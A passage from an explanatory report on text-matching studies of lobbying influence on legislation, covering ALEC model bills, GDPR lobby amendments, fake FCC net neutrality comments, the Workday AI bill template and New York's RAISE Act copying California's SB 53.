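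He tested this without text matching. An internal ALEC scorecard for 1995 listed 231 laws based on its model bills in the 49 states whose legislatures met that year. He compared each state's count with a survey of how legislators spent their time and with measures of ideology and legislative resources. The average state had passed five ALEC bills. His statistical model predicted 14 where legislators spent the least time on policy relative to other work, such as campaigning, and about two where they spent the most. It also predicted eight bills in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal.

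He then looked at 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. Committee leaders usually have more staff, so he expected them to rely on ALEC less. Legislators with no leadership post took a predicted 17 per cent of their bills from ALEC, and those with three or more posts took 7 per cent. The gap was much wider among the most conservative legislators, at 35 per cent against 10, and there was no detectable gap among the most liberal.

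Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin later used text matching and also found that legislatures with part-time members, few staff and short sessions were more likely to introduce and enact business-backed bills. Text matching alone could produce this result misleadingly, because a well-staffed legislature can rewrite a borrowed idea in its own words, so the software might miss its copying and find only that of legislatures with fewer resources. The 1995 scorecard makes this explanation less likely, because ALEC's staff compiled it from what they knew of each law.

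ALEC had a motive to exaggerate its success in the scorecard, but it meant the document for internal use, and Hertel-Fernandez found nearly all the listed bills when he checked ten states. The scorecard also covers only one year. States that passed many ALEC bills in 1995 tended to do so again in 2009 (a correlation of 0.43), but the correlation with 2008 was weaker (0.21).

*How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015) reports that Mary Kroeger found almost the opposite pattern among individuals, with more experienced and better-resourced legislators more likely to introduce ALEC bills. The findings may differ partly because introducing a bill is different from passing one. In 1995 California and New York, which have large professional legislatures, were among the five states that introduced the most ALEC bills, but neither was among the five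 that enacted the most. Senior legislators with staff may also introduce more bills of every kind, so that ALEC's share falls even as the number rises. The claim that weak legislatures *pass* more model bills therefore has better support than the claim that inexperienced legislators are the ones who introduce them.

### Copying from allies and from other states

None of these studies can show what legislators would have done without the model bills, as Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges. A conservative legislator who wanted to cut business taxes might have found another bill to copy, or written a worse one. His results suggest that ALEC mainly helped legislators who already agreed with it, since a lack of resources made a large difference in conservative states and little or none in liberal ones. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon representative, called ALEC a great resource for someone whose staff was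 his wife, working half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week.

This help can still change the law, because it affects which of many possible conservative bills a busy legislator takes up, and the details usually favour whoever wrote them. Patrick Hope, a Virginia delegate who co-chaired the state's progressive caucus, said that even some of its members had sponsored ALEC bills because someone had presented the bills as simply good for business. Such cases are better evidence of influence than a match with a committed ally, because the group's wording conflicted with the sponsor's usual views. About 36 per cent of the non-Republican legislators in the ten-state sample had sponsored at least one ALEC bill.

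Text can also reach a state indirectly. ALEC's 2005 template for self-defence laws followed a similar law that Florida had adopted earlier that year, and Oklahoma's 2011 law then repeated whole passages of the template. A program would correctly match Oklahoma's law with ALEC's template, although the policy had started in Florida. Some legislators also hide the source. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a state legislator he took ideas home from ALEC meetings and would "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

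Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray compared state laws on 12 issues and found that, other things being equal, the laws were more alike when a model bill was available. This suggests that model bills make state policy more uniform across many subjects. But organisations tend to write model bills on issues where they are already campaigning nationally, and those campaigns could produce some of the similarity on their own.

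Liberal groups write model bills too. The State Innovation Exchange offers them to progressive legislators, and GLSEN, which works on the treatment of gay and lesbian students, has promoted its own. The Center for Public Integrity described the State Innovation Exchange as in effect ALEC's liberal counterpart, but Hertel-Fernandez considered its predecessor far too small to count as one. He did not measure how often legislatures copied liberal groups' bills, so his 1995 data cannot show whether understaffed legislatures are especially open to business or to any group that brings a finished bill.

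### City-owned broadband

Several states have passed laws that stop or discourage cities from running their own internet networks. In these laws a state preempts its cities, and cable and telephone companies had an obvious interest in them. ALEC's template, the Municipal Telecommunications Private Industry Safeguards Act, requires a city to hold hearings and commission a feasibility study before it sells such services. AT&T had a seat on ALEC's private-sector board. ALEC has also promoted preemption on other subjects. Hertel-Fernandez describes how the National Restaurant Association worked with it to distribute a model bill that overrode city rules on paid sick leave.

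ALEC's template still explains only part of the pattern. Texas and Missouri restricted city telecommunications services in the 1990s, before ALEC adopted the template. Later laws took different forms. North Carolina's 2011 law limited where cities could offer service and how they could price it. Time Warner Cable lobbied for that law after the city of Wilson built its own network. Tennessee barred city electric utilities from selling broadband outside the area where they sold power, which stopped Chattanooga from serving its neighbours.

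A text search would give these laws low similarity scores, although companies in the same industry wanted all of them. Local lobbying records and accounts of the negotiations are more useful here than the text.

In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, voted to preempt the North Carolina and Tennessee laws, but a federal appeals court ruled the next year that the FCC lacked the authority. An industry's view of preemption often depends on which level of government is friendlier to it, and some of the companies that wanted states to override cities in this fight had reason to want federal regulators kept out.

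### Lobby papers and the EU data protection regulation

In January 2012 the European Commission proposed the data protection regulation now known as the GDPR. Members of the European Parliament tabled thousands of amendments, and lobbyists sent them suggested wording. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems noticed that some amendments closely resembled papers from Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and the European Banking Federation, according to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*. In February 2013 the website LobbyPlag began publishing the texts side by side. The Daily Dot reported 64 identical passages.

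The best-known figures are for three British Conservatives, Malcolm Harbour (25.45 per cent), Sajjad Karim (23.64) and Giles Chichester (22.73). Privacy International described these as the share of the *content* of their amendments that came from lobby papers. The Open Rights Group's *LobbyPlag brief*, written while the amendments were still in committee, gives them as the share of *amendments* that contained any lobby content. The second reading is probably right, since 14 out of 55 amendments is 25.45 per cent. It is also much less damning, because an amendment with one borrowed sentence counts in full.

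In the brief's clause-by-clause comparison, Harbour's amendment on consent repeated a passage from Amazon and eBay word for word, and other MEPs tabled the same text in two more committees. But MEPs also edited what they borrowed. Harbour and a colleague copied the American Chamber of Commerce's definition of "pseudonymous" data and then added an exception that made it weaker still. The European Banking Federation had asked only for data protection officers to be less independent, but two liberal MEPs wanted to abolish the requirement for companies to appoint one. A third liberal, Morten Løkkegaard, narrowed a banking proposal by leaving out one of its clauses.

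Changes like these suggest that some MEPs read the lobby papers and agreed with them. Harbour gave a similar account to Hastings (2013), in *Lobbyists' demands were 'copied into law by MEPs'*, saying he had consulted widely and tabled the amendments he thought best. Others seem to have paid less attention. Marco Maas, who set up LobbyPlag, said a German MEP did not know where the wording of one of his amendments came from.

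The clearest case came from a television documentary that November. Louis Michel, a Belgian MEP, had tabled 229 amendments. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Belgian MEP in lobby amendments scandal* (2013) recounts that Michel said he had never met lobbyists, and then that his assistant had submitted the industry amendments without his knowledge. The assistant resigned and confirmed having met interest groups. Michel withdrew between 80 and 90 of the amendments. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, classed 158 of the 229 as strongly anti-privacy. EUobserver reported that his office had copied more than 150. These are separate findings, because an MEP can weaken privacy without copying a lobbyist, or the reverse.

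Privacy groups drafted amendments as well. Civic Tech Field Guide's description of LobbyPlag lists privacy organisations among the sources MEPs copied. Monica Horten, an academic who studies internet policy, found a striking number of amendments based on privacy groups' work. In *EU privacy lobbying amendments* (2013), she asked whether copying from a company could be wrong if copying from a campaign group was fine. According to DW, Maas answered that companies accounted for far more of the copied passages. That may well be true, but the sample was uneven. MEPs worried about industry lobbying had leaked many of the papers, so LobbyPlag was more likely to have a bank's draft than a privacy group's. *Shifting battlegrounds* (2026) avoids this problem by analysing all the lobby documents from two consultations on the regulation, but it sorts them by topic and does not look for copying.

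EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found copied wording in the opinion adopted by the Parliament's internal market committee. The companies had wanted weaker penalties, but the final regulation of 2016 set the maximum fine at 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, up from 2 per cent in the original proposal. Banks had asked for companies to be able to process data in the "legitimate interest" of a third party, and the regulation allows it. But the EU's 1995 data protection directive already allowed it, so legislators may have kept the existing rule.

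Companies were also on both sides. *Choosing lobbying sides* (Atikcan and Chalmers 2019) used a dataset of lobbying on the regulation and found that finance and retail firms tended to oppose it, while a larger and more varied group of firms with greater lobbying resources was on the other side. A collection of papers from Amazon, eBay and the banks does not show this.

### The net neutrality comments

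In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging for faster delivery. The proposal drew about 22 million public comments. Copying in these comments differs from copying in bills because citizens often sign form letters, and nobody expects the wording to be their own. The important question is whether the person named on the letter agreed to send it.

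In a Pew Research Center study, Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017) analysed 21.7 million public comments to the Federal Communications Commission about net neutrality rules. They treated two comments as the same if their cosine similarity, the word-count measure described earlier, was at least 0.95. Only 6 per cent of comments were unique. The most common text, which supported the rules, appeared 2.8 million times and came from the campaign site battleforthenet.com. Three texts against the rules, together about 2.4 million comments, came from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance.

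On nine occasions the FCC received more than 75,000 comments in the same second. The largest burst was 475,482 comments supporting net neutrality. Such bursts are good evidence of automated submission but not of fraud, since a campaign can collect real signatures and upload them in one batch.

A campaign can avoid this kind of detection by varying the words. A template with six blanks that have 3, 2, 4, 5, 3 and 4 choices can produce 1,440 different comments. The data scientist Jeff Kao described his search for such templates in Hacker Noon's *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked* (2017). He removed exact duplicates, which left about 3 million texts, and used embeddings to group those with similar meanings. The largest group supporting repeal held 1.3 million comments built from the same sentences with different synonyms. Technology Policy Institute's *Public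 Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) points out that this pattern doesn't prove the signers were fake, since a real person could have picked the words and signed.

Fewer than 800,000 comments belonged to no group. Kao read a random 1,000 of them and found three that clearly favoured repeal, so he estimated that 99.7 per cent supported the rules. He disclosed that he had once clerked for an FCC commissioner who supported the rules. *Filtering Out the Bots* (Singel, 2018) matched 646,041 of these comments to congressional districts to show lawmakers what their constituents thought. The 99.7 per cent estimate covers only people who cared enough to write their own letter, who are a poor sample of the public, and it leaves out everyone who honestly signed a form letter.

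Two surveys asked people whether they had sent the comments filed under their names. Of the 2,757 people the Wall Street Journal contacted, 72 per cent said they had not. Startup Policy Lab drew a sample of 450,000 commenters. Among those who responded, 88 per cent of people linked to pro-repeal comments denied sending them, compared with 4 per cent of people linked to comments in favour of the rules, according to Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017). A reader in December 2017 would have concluded from these results that nearly all the fake comments supported repeal.

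In May 2021 the New York Attorney General, Letitia James, published an investigation that showed this was wrong. Her office had obtained internal documents and found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, and that the fake comments were split almost evenly between the two sides (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

| Source of the fake comments | Side | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors working for Broadband for America, an industry group that spent $4.2 million | Repeal | Over 8.5 million |
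| A 19-year-old college student using automated software | Keep the rules | Over 7.7 million |
| Unknown | Keep the rules | Over 1.6 million |

The student used made-up names, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The surveys probably missed his comments because invented people cannot answer a survey. The industry's vendors used the names and addresses of real people, who could reply that they had never heard of the comment. Other methods of checking also miss some kinds of fake comments.

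Nobody has shown that a pro-neutrality organisation paid for fake comments, whereas Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, funded the campaign for repeal. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reported that the Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. The office did find that the organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role. Broadband for America also funded an early study of the comments by the consulting firm Emprata, which found many form letters and bots, according to TechSpot. The largest vendor, Fluent, was responsible for about 4.8 million comments. Fluent and two other vendors agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and three more settled for a total of $615,000 in 2023, Insurance Journal (2023) reported.

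According to internal documents, the campaign was meant to give Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. Pai had already proposed the repeal when the comments arrived, and the commission approved it that December. The campaign is therefore a well-documented attempt at influence with no demonstrated effect on the decision.

Anyone who wants to sway a federal agency can still use the same tactics, including at the FTC, which asked in July 2026 for comments on preempting state AI laws. Some of the vendors had already sent more than a million comments and messages in other proceedings. A language model could now write every comment from scratch, leaving no template to find. Grouping the comments by meaning would still put them together, but the group would also include real people who hold the same opinion.

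## Text matching applied to AI bills

Several research groups have now applied text matching to AI legislation. A search for copies of a known model bill can start with that bill's text, but researchers studying AI legislation must first decide which bills are about AI, and their counts differ by a factor of five.

### Which bills count

The ACLU and Brown University study covers 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 and is described in full in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025). *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) uses 3,124 state bills. Eunji Emily Kim's Georgia Tech dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, covers 2017 to 2025 but includes only just over 600 bills. Some researchers use a list compiled by someone else. *Investigating the politics and content of US State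 artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) uses the National Conference of State Legislatures' list of AI bills for 2018 to 2022.

Counts for 2025 alone vary as widely. The tracking service MultiState found 1,136 AI-related bills, a figure that the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank, used to dispute the Trump administration's account of state regulation. CAID, the University of Denver group behind Langehennig and Roney's work, counted 657 "core" AI bills. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan) reports that NCSL tracked 589 aimed at the private sector. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* reports 260 measures up to late June.

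| Count for 2025 | What it includes | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | AI-related bills | 1,136 | 136 |
| CAID | "Core" AI bills | 657 | Not given |
| NCSL | Private-sector AI bills | 589 | Not given |
| Brookings | AI measures, to 27 June | 260 | 22 |

In the preemption debate, the administration has cited about 1,200 state AI bills as evidence of a coming patchwork. The Institute for Family Studies answered that only 26 of the 136 enacted in 2025 directly regulate AI companies. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) pointed out that Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, had put the number of substantive bills at a few dozen. The number of enacted laws that bind companies better measures what they must comply with now, though the number of introduced bills indicates how much they have to monitor and perhaps what may come.

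The choice of which AI bills to include also changes the result of a text search. Langehennig and Roney found that one in four AI bills only set up a task force, study or report, and about 30 per cent of the bills in the ACLU and Brown study focus on task forces. These bills will almost never match a template for regulating hiring software, so including them lowers the share of bills that appear to be copies.

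### The ACLU and Brown University study

Pham and colleagues took their bills from the Open States database. They kept a bill if it contained "artificial intelligence" or a phrase such as "automated decision", or if it used enough of about fifty other keywords. This rule excluded an Arizona pornography bill that mentioned facial recognition once. The search also missed a Utah bill they already knew about until they added a phrase to catch it, so other bills with unusual vocabulary may be missing too.

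They then left out about 89 budget bills and Puerto Rico's bills, which are mostly in Spanish, and used only the latest version of each remaining bill. In the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words, they kept only the opening and the passages around AI keywords, on average 23 per cent of the text. The search could therefore miss copied language in a long bill if no keyword was near it.

Software splits each text into sentences and drops those shorter than ten words. It then measures how closely each sentence of the model bill resembles the text of the other bill, using a score called the partial ratio. This score depends on how many characters a drafter would have to insert or delete to turn the shorter passage into the closest stretch of the longer one. A score of 100 means that the longer passage contains the whole of the shorter one, so a sentence copied exactly, with an exemption added at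 the end, would still score 100. The researchers called a bill "highly similar" to a model bill if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80 or more.

The researchers searched for three model bills. One came from Workday, a large human-resources software company. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law released another, the Online Civil Rights Act, in December 2023. ALEC finalised the third, its Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, in August 2024.

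The AI Civil Rights Act, which senators introduced in September 2024, was a test case for the method with a known answer, because the bill openly built on the Lawyers' Committee's template. The comparison showed an almost one-to-one match, with the sentences in the same order and a visible break where the senators had left out the template's title on data security.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total | Where |
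|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Congress 5; Illinois, Massachusetts and New York 2 each; Washington 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | Illinois 3; California 2; New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington 1 each |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

The three templates together account for at most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or 1.4 per cent. The civil-rights template matched more bills than the company's and was the only one with matches in Congress. The ACLU is not neutral, since it endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act and one of its lawyers has publicly criticised the Workday bill. But the researchers applied the same test to both sides, and the result gives little support to the idea that industry templates dominate AI legislation.

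The 12 to 9 lead might have reversed if the cutoff had been a share of each template's sentences instead of a fixed ten. A fixed cutoff should normally make matching easier for a longer template, which has more sentences that could match, but Pham and colleagues describe it as stricter for the Lawyers' Committee's bill because that bill is longer.

Some of the matching bills may also predate the templates they resemble. The Lawyers' Committee released its template in December 2023, but four of the study's matches date from that year. At least some of them probably share an older source with the template, such as an earlier privacy bill. ALEC finalised its text in August 2024, after most legislatures had finished for the year, but two of its four matches date from 2024. Utah, one of the matching states, had enacted its own AI law that March, and ALEC may have borrowed from it, much as ALEC's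 self-defence template followed Florida's law. Three of the Workday matches date from 2023, before the company's bill became public. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether Workday had already shared its draft privately or had based the draft on those bills. Up to nine of the 25 matches may therefore have influenced a template or shared a source with it.

The number of bills matching Workday's text fell from five in 2024 to one in 2025, in a sample that stops in April. The researchers suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed. That is plausible, but sponsors could also have switched to drafting from another text, such as Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and numbers this small can change by chance.

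### The Workday bill

The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, published in March 2024, first revealed the company's template. The news site had obtained a draft marked confidential and found language closely resembling the draft's central elements in bills from California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington.

Critics objected most to one line, which appeared with slight variations in all six states' bills. It limited the rules to automated tools that a company had developed and marketed, or modified, to be "the controlling factor in making a consequential decision". An employer could avoid the law by saying that a manager made the final choice. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law". The template also relied on companies'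 own impact assessments instead of independent audits, and it gave workers no right to sue.

A Workday spokesperson defended the distinction, saying that the law should separate decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed person uses AI's suggestions and remains accountable. The company called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and noted that the California bill would give oversight to the state attorney general and civil rights department. It also said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island.

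That denial is compatible with the text. Illinois and Rhode Island account for four of the nine Workday matches in the ACLU and Brown study, and their legislators could have taken the wording from another state. One obvious route was a working group of legislators from many states who wanted similar AI laws, run by Connecticut state senator James Maroney. A Workday executive presented the company's ideas to the group on 1 March 2024. The six bills already existed by then, so that meeting cannot explain them, but it shows how one company's text can reach legislators in states where it has no lobbyist.

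The sponsors who spoke to The Record acknowledged the connection. Maroney said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill. Clyde Shavers, a Washington state representative, said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies and had talked to a California legislator with a similar bill. When Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced that California bill, her press release quoted Chandler Morse, a Workday vice-president, who said the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development". Shavers argued that legislatures should collaborate so that businesses working with AI do not face conflicting laws.

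Companies also cite uniformity as a reason for federal preemption, and states can achieve it without Congress by copying a common text. But uniformity alone doesn't explain why that text should define its scope by the "controlling factor" test, since states could have harmonised just as well around a broader definition. The company's choice of template therefore mattered even to legislators who wanted only consistency.

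Morse told Maryland legislators in October 2023 that Workday was holding active discussions in at least five state capitals, but at the time of the article nobody had introduced a version of the bill in Maryland. A study that starts with matching bills leaves out cases like this and so makes lobbying look more effective than it is.

### Why the counts differ

*Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*, a guide from the Communications Workers of America union, lists "Workday bills" in at least 11 states. The number comes from an October 2024 presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology.

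| Source | States | How a bill qualified |
|---|---|---|
| The Record | California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island, Washington | A reporter found closely similar central provisions |
| Pham and colleagues | California, Illinois, New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Washington | At least ten similar sentences |
| CWA | All seven states above, plus Colorado, Georgia, Vermont and Virginia | No test stated |

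The union's list is later than The Record's and seems to use a looser standard for resemblance, so it may include bills that took the same general approach in different words. The guide also recommends Colorado's 2024 law as a pro-worker example, so the "Workday bill" it counts in Colorado is presumably a different one, or else the label covers bills with little in common. The union benefits from a high count and Workday from a low one. Without the bill numbers and a stated test for resemblance, nobody can check the claim that the company's template reached 11 states.

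Connecticut's bill fell below the ten-sentence threshold, although The Record had found key language in it that matched the template almost word for word. Maroney said at the time that he was still refining the bill, and Pham and colleagues analysed only the latest version of each bill, so his later edits may have removed the borrowed text. In their short account in *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) say they found Oklahoma's bill in addition to The Record's six, but they don't mention that Connecticut's had dropped out.

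A threshold of ten sentences is also better for estimating how many legislators started from the company's document than for finding every bill that includes its main request. A legislator who borrowed only the "controlling factor" line would have one matching sentence, and the study would count the bill as unrelated to Workday's. Yet the critics say that line decides whether the rest of the law applies to anyone. To find out how widely legislators adopted it, a researcher should search for the line by itself and read every bill that contains something like it.

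It would also help to report results at several cutoffs, as Memon and colleagues did for state guidance on AI in schools. They counted shared phrases of five, eight and ten words, and sentences that matched at three levels of similarity. Readers can then see whether a link between two documents holds at stricter cutoffs.

### Similarity without influence

Kim's dissertation was broader in scope than the ACLU and Brown study, which looked only for the descendants of three known texts. Kim compared AI bills with each other and found four patterns of similarity. Legislators reintroduced their own state's failed bills in later sessions, and they filed near-duplicates within a single session. Bills in different states used similar language about AI. Copying from another state's earlier session was limited. Kim concluded that similarity often reflects routine and political signalling more than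 the direct spread of policy from state to state. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference summary of an analysis of over 600 bills from the same years, reports that copying between states was rare and consisted mostly of definitions.

This fits the 1.4 per cent that matched a model bill in the ACLU and Brown study, and it affects how to read that study's counts. The nine Workday bills come from six states, and three are from Illinois. If two of the Illinois bills are a reintroduction or a companion bill in the other chamber, one sponsor adopted the template, not three. Pham and colleagues do not report excluding such repeats. The number of states or separate sponsors would better measure how far a template spread.

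Drafters can also arrive at similar wording because they face the same task. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of governments' public lists of the AI systems they use, notes that similarities among them may come from common administrative problems, widely shared norms or the limited vocabulary for describing AI. The same applies to bills, since there are a limited number of ways to define a chatbot.

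The copied text is mostly definitions, which matter because they settle which companies and systems a law covers. The "controlling factor" line does this, as does the revenue threshold in the frontier AI laws. A company that could write only one part of a bill might well choose the definitions. Kim's finding is therefore good evidence against large-scale copying of whole AI bills, but much weaker evidence against influence over what the bills do.

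### New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53

The clearest case of copying between states came too late for the ACLU and Brown study. California enacted SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, that June. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with California's, according to Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an*. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendment reached the legislature on 8 January 2026, and she signed it on 27 March, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

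The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, reported that the "industry-friendly" provisions New York took from California are about a 95 per cent match with the original. It did not explain how it calculated the figure. The figure covers only provisions the outlet had already identified as taken from California, so a high number is almost guaranteed. If those provisions made up half of the amendment and nothing else matched, the figure for the whole document would be about 48 per cent.

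Anyone can check the claim by comparing AGORA's archived copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Part of the law | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 12 | The same 12 in the same order, plus 4 more |
| Legislative findings | 16 | 10 of the 16 in the same order, lightly edited |
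| Published safety framework | Describes "how" the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail how" it "handles" the same ten |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

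The changes to the definitions are mostly to numerals and cross-references, such as "fifty" in place of "50". New York's findings also retain "wildfire forecasting and prevention" in a short list of AI's benefits, a more obvious example for drafters in California than in New York. The amendment would easily pass the ten-sentence test.

Text similarity is a poor measure of the disputed changes. California's sentence requiring a safety framework has 43 words. New York added "in detail" and replaced one verb. With 2 points for each matching word and −1 for each mismatch or gap, the two sentences score 81 out of a possible 86. Yet City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists that change among the legislators' gains. New York cut the reporting deadline to a fifth of California's, and the deadline also takes up only a few words.

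The overlap shows that whoever drafted the amendment worked from California's final text. SB 53 was already law, so the language must have passed from California to New York. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a last-minute change to SB 53 made the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) reportable only if it led to death or injury. New York's original bill had no such condition, but the amendment includes it in California's exact words, which a drafter working from an earlier version of SB 53 would not have had.

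Comparing the texts cannot show who wanted the change, but interviews provide part of the answer. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored the RAISE Act, confirmed to the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach. Her office's reasons are harder to establish. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, note that Hochul gave no public explanation for the shift, and think the California framework likely seemed less exposed to an industry backlash. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". That is a reason to want a more precise text, but not necessarily California's.

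The San Francisco Public Press attributes the result to industry pressure, and an expensive campaign against the RAISE Act was under way while Hochul decided. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that a super PAC had frightened her. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations have no effect on her decisions. The best evidence that industry did not simply dictate the text comes from Lapowsky's sources, who favoured the stricter bill. They said that Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and that Hochul's proposal went beyond what the group was seeking. With days left before a deadline, Hochul also had a practical reason to use SB 53, a finished law from another large state that the biggest AI companies already had to obey.

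Industry may also have influenced New York's law through California's SB 53, without asking New York lawmakers for anything. The San Francisco Public Press reported that late changes to SB 53 cut its fines, narrowed its whistleblower protections and removed independent audits after companies complained about early drafts. Any state that copies the final text also copies those concessions. Comparing successive versions of SB 53 would show when each concession appeared but not who requested it. California officials declined to release records that might show who did.

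Preference attainment differs by clause. New York's legislators won some changes, including the 72-hour deadline, but they lost a ban on releasing unsafe models, and penalties fell by 90 per cent. A company that wanted one standard for both states got most of what it wanted. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) also found that the laws had moved closer together but still differed in ways that could affect compliance.

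Other states have since drawn on the same text. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report that Massachusetts's S. 2630 reproduces it, while bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah add to it, for example by requiring plans to protect children. Michigan's HB 4668 is closer to the original RAISE Act. Counting every similar pair among these bills would produce many matches from one Californian source. Sorting the bills by which version of which law they follow would be more informative, and the condition about stolen weights is a useful marker for doing so.

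### Federal text

Published text-matching research has barely covered the federal side of the preemption debate. The ACLU and Brown study includes 240 congressional bills, but its data collection ended weeks before the House passed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025. No published study seems to have compared the moratorium clauses, the June 2026 draft or the FRONTIER Act with industry and advocacy proposals. There are few enough of these texts for a researcher to collect them by hand.

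| Federal text | Earlier texts to compare | Innocent reason for a match |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Trade group letters, public comments, older moratoriums | Standard preemption wording |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Public comments on the plan | Many commenters asked for the same thing |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | State frontier laws, company and safety-group proposals | The sponsors openly adopted state standards |
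| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The June draft and responses to it | The sponsors reused their own work |

The moratorium clause is short and opens with wording Congress has used for decades. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from taxing internet access for three years, also applied to any "State or political subdivision thereof". A match on such words shows only that both drafters knew the standard wording. Researchers should therefore build their list of boilerplate from earlier federal preemption clauses rather than from AI bills. The remaining text describes the laws to be displaced, the length of the ban and the exceptions. The 2025 clause covered automated decision systems as well as AI models, while the 2026 draft covered only laws "specifically regulating the development" of models. Two clauses with the same purpose may thus share almost no distinctive wording.

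For the 2026 bills, a sensible first step is to align the June draft with the California, New York and Illinois laws and set aside every passage that comes from them. The researcher should then compare only the remaining text, which federal drafters wrote or took from somewhere else, with proposals from companies and safety groups. Otherwise, any group that had endorsed SB 53 would appear to have written the federal bill.

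The next step is to search by meaning as well as by wording, because people use letters and comments to argue for a provision without drafting its text. The assistant proposed in *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* could do both kinds of search.

To estimate how often matches arise by chance, a researcher can run the same search on a control group of documents written after the federal bill, which therefore could not have been sources for it. If the bill resembles later letters as strongly as earlier ones, the earlier matches are poor evidence of copying. Later documents may quote the bill, which makes the test more demanding, so the researcher should remove direct quotations first.

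The largest set of documents is the public comments on the AI Action Plan. The White House asked for comments in February 2025, received more than 10,000 and published the plan in July. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Jeloka and Yashiro, 2025), cited in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), examined the technology industry, civil society and the plan. To study preemption, a researcher would code each commenter's requests and compare them with the plan. OpenAI, for instance, asked for relief from state AI bills. The plan did not preempt state law, but it directed agencies to steer AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. On a scale from no federal action to full preemption, OpenAI got part of what it asked for.

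The main weakness of using comments is that many commenters may ask for the same thing. If hundreds of them complain about a patchwork of state laws, the plan's agreement with them doesn't show whose comment mattered, or whether officials already held that view. Requests that only one or two commenters made are more useful. If the plan adopted an unusual request, with an unusual detail attached, it could have come from few other places.

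Citations could provide such details. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that over half of those who submitted public comments on AI regulation cited their own work. A federal document that cites a little-known report soon after its author submitted it would be a promising lead. But industry commenters cited less evidence of every kind than any other group except individual members of the public, and most of what they cited was websites. Tracing citations would therefore tend to find the influence of universities, and of the few organisations that repeatedly submit their own research, more easily than that of companies.

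## What lobbying reports record and leave out

Text matching can show that a bill resembles a company's proposal, but not whether the company spoke to anyone about it. The quarterly reports that federal law requires from paid lobbyists help with this. Anyone can download them and count the companies and groups that were active on AI while Congress considered the moratorium, but the reports contain much less about what those groups wanted.

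### Who has to register

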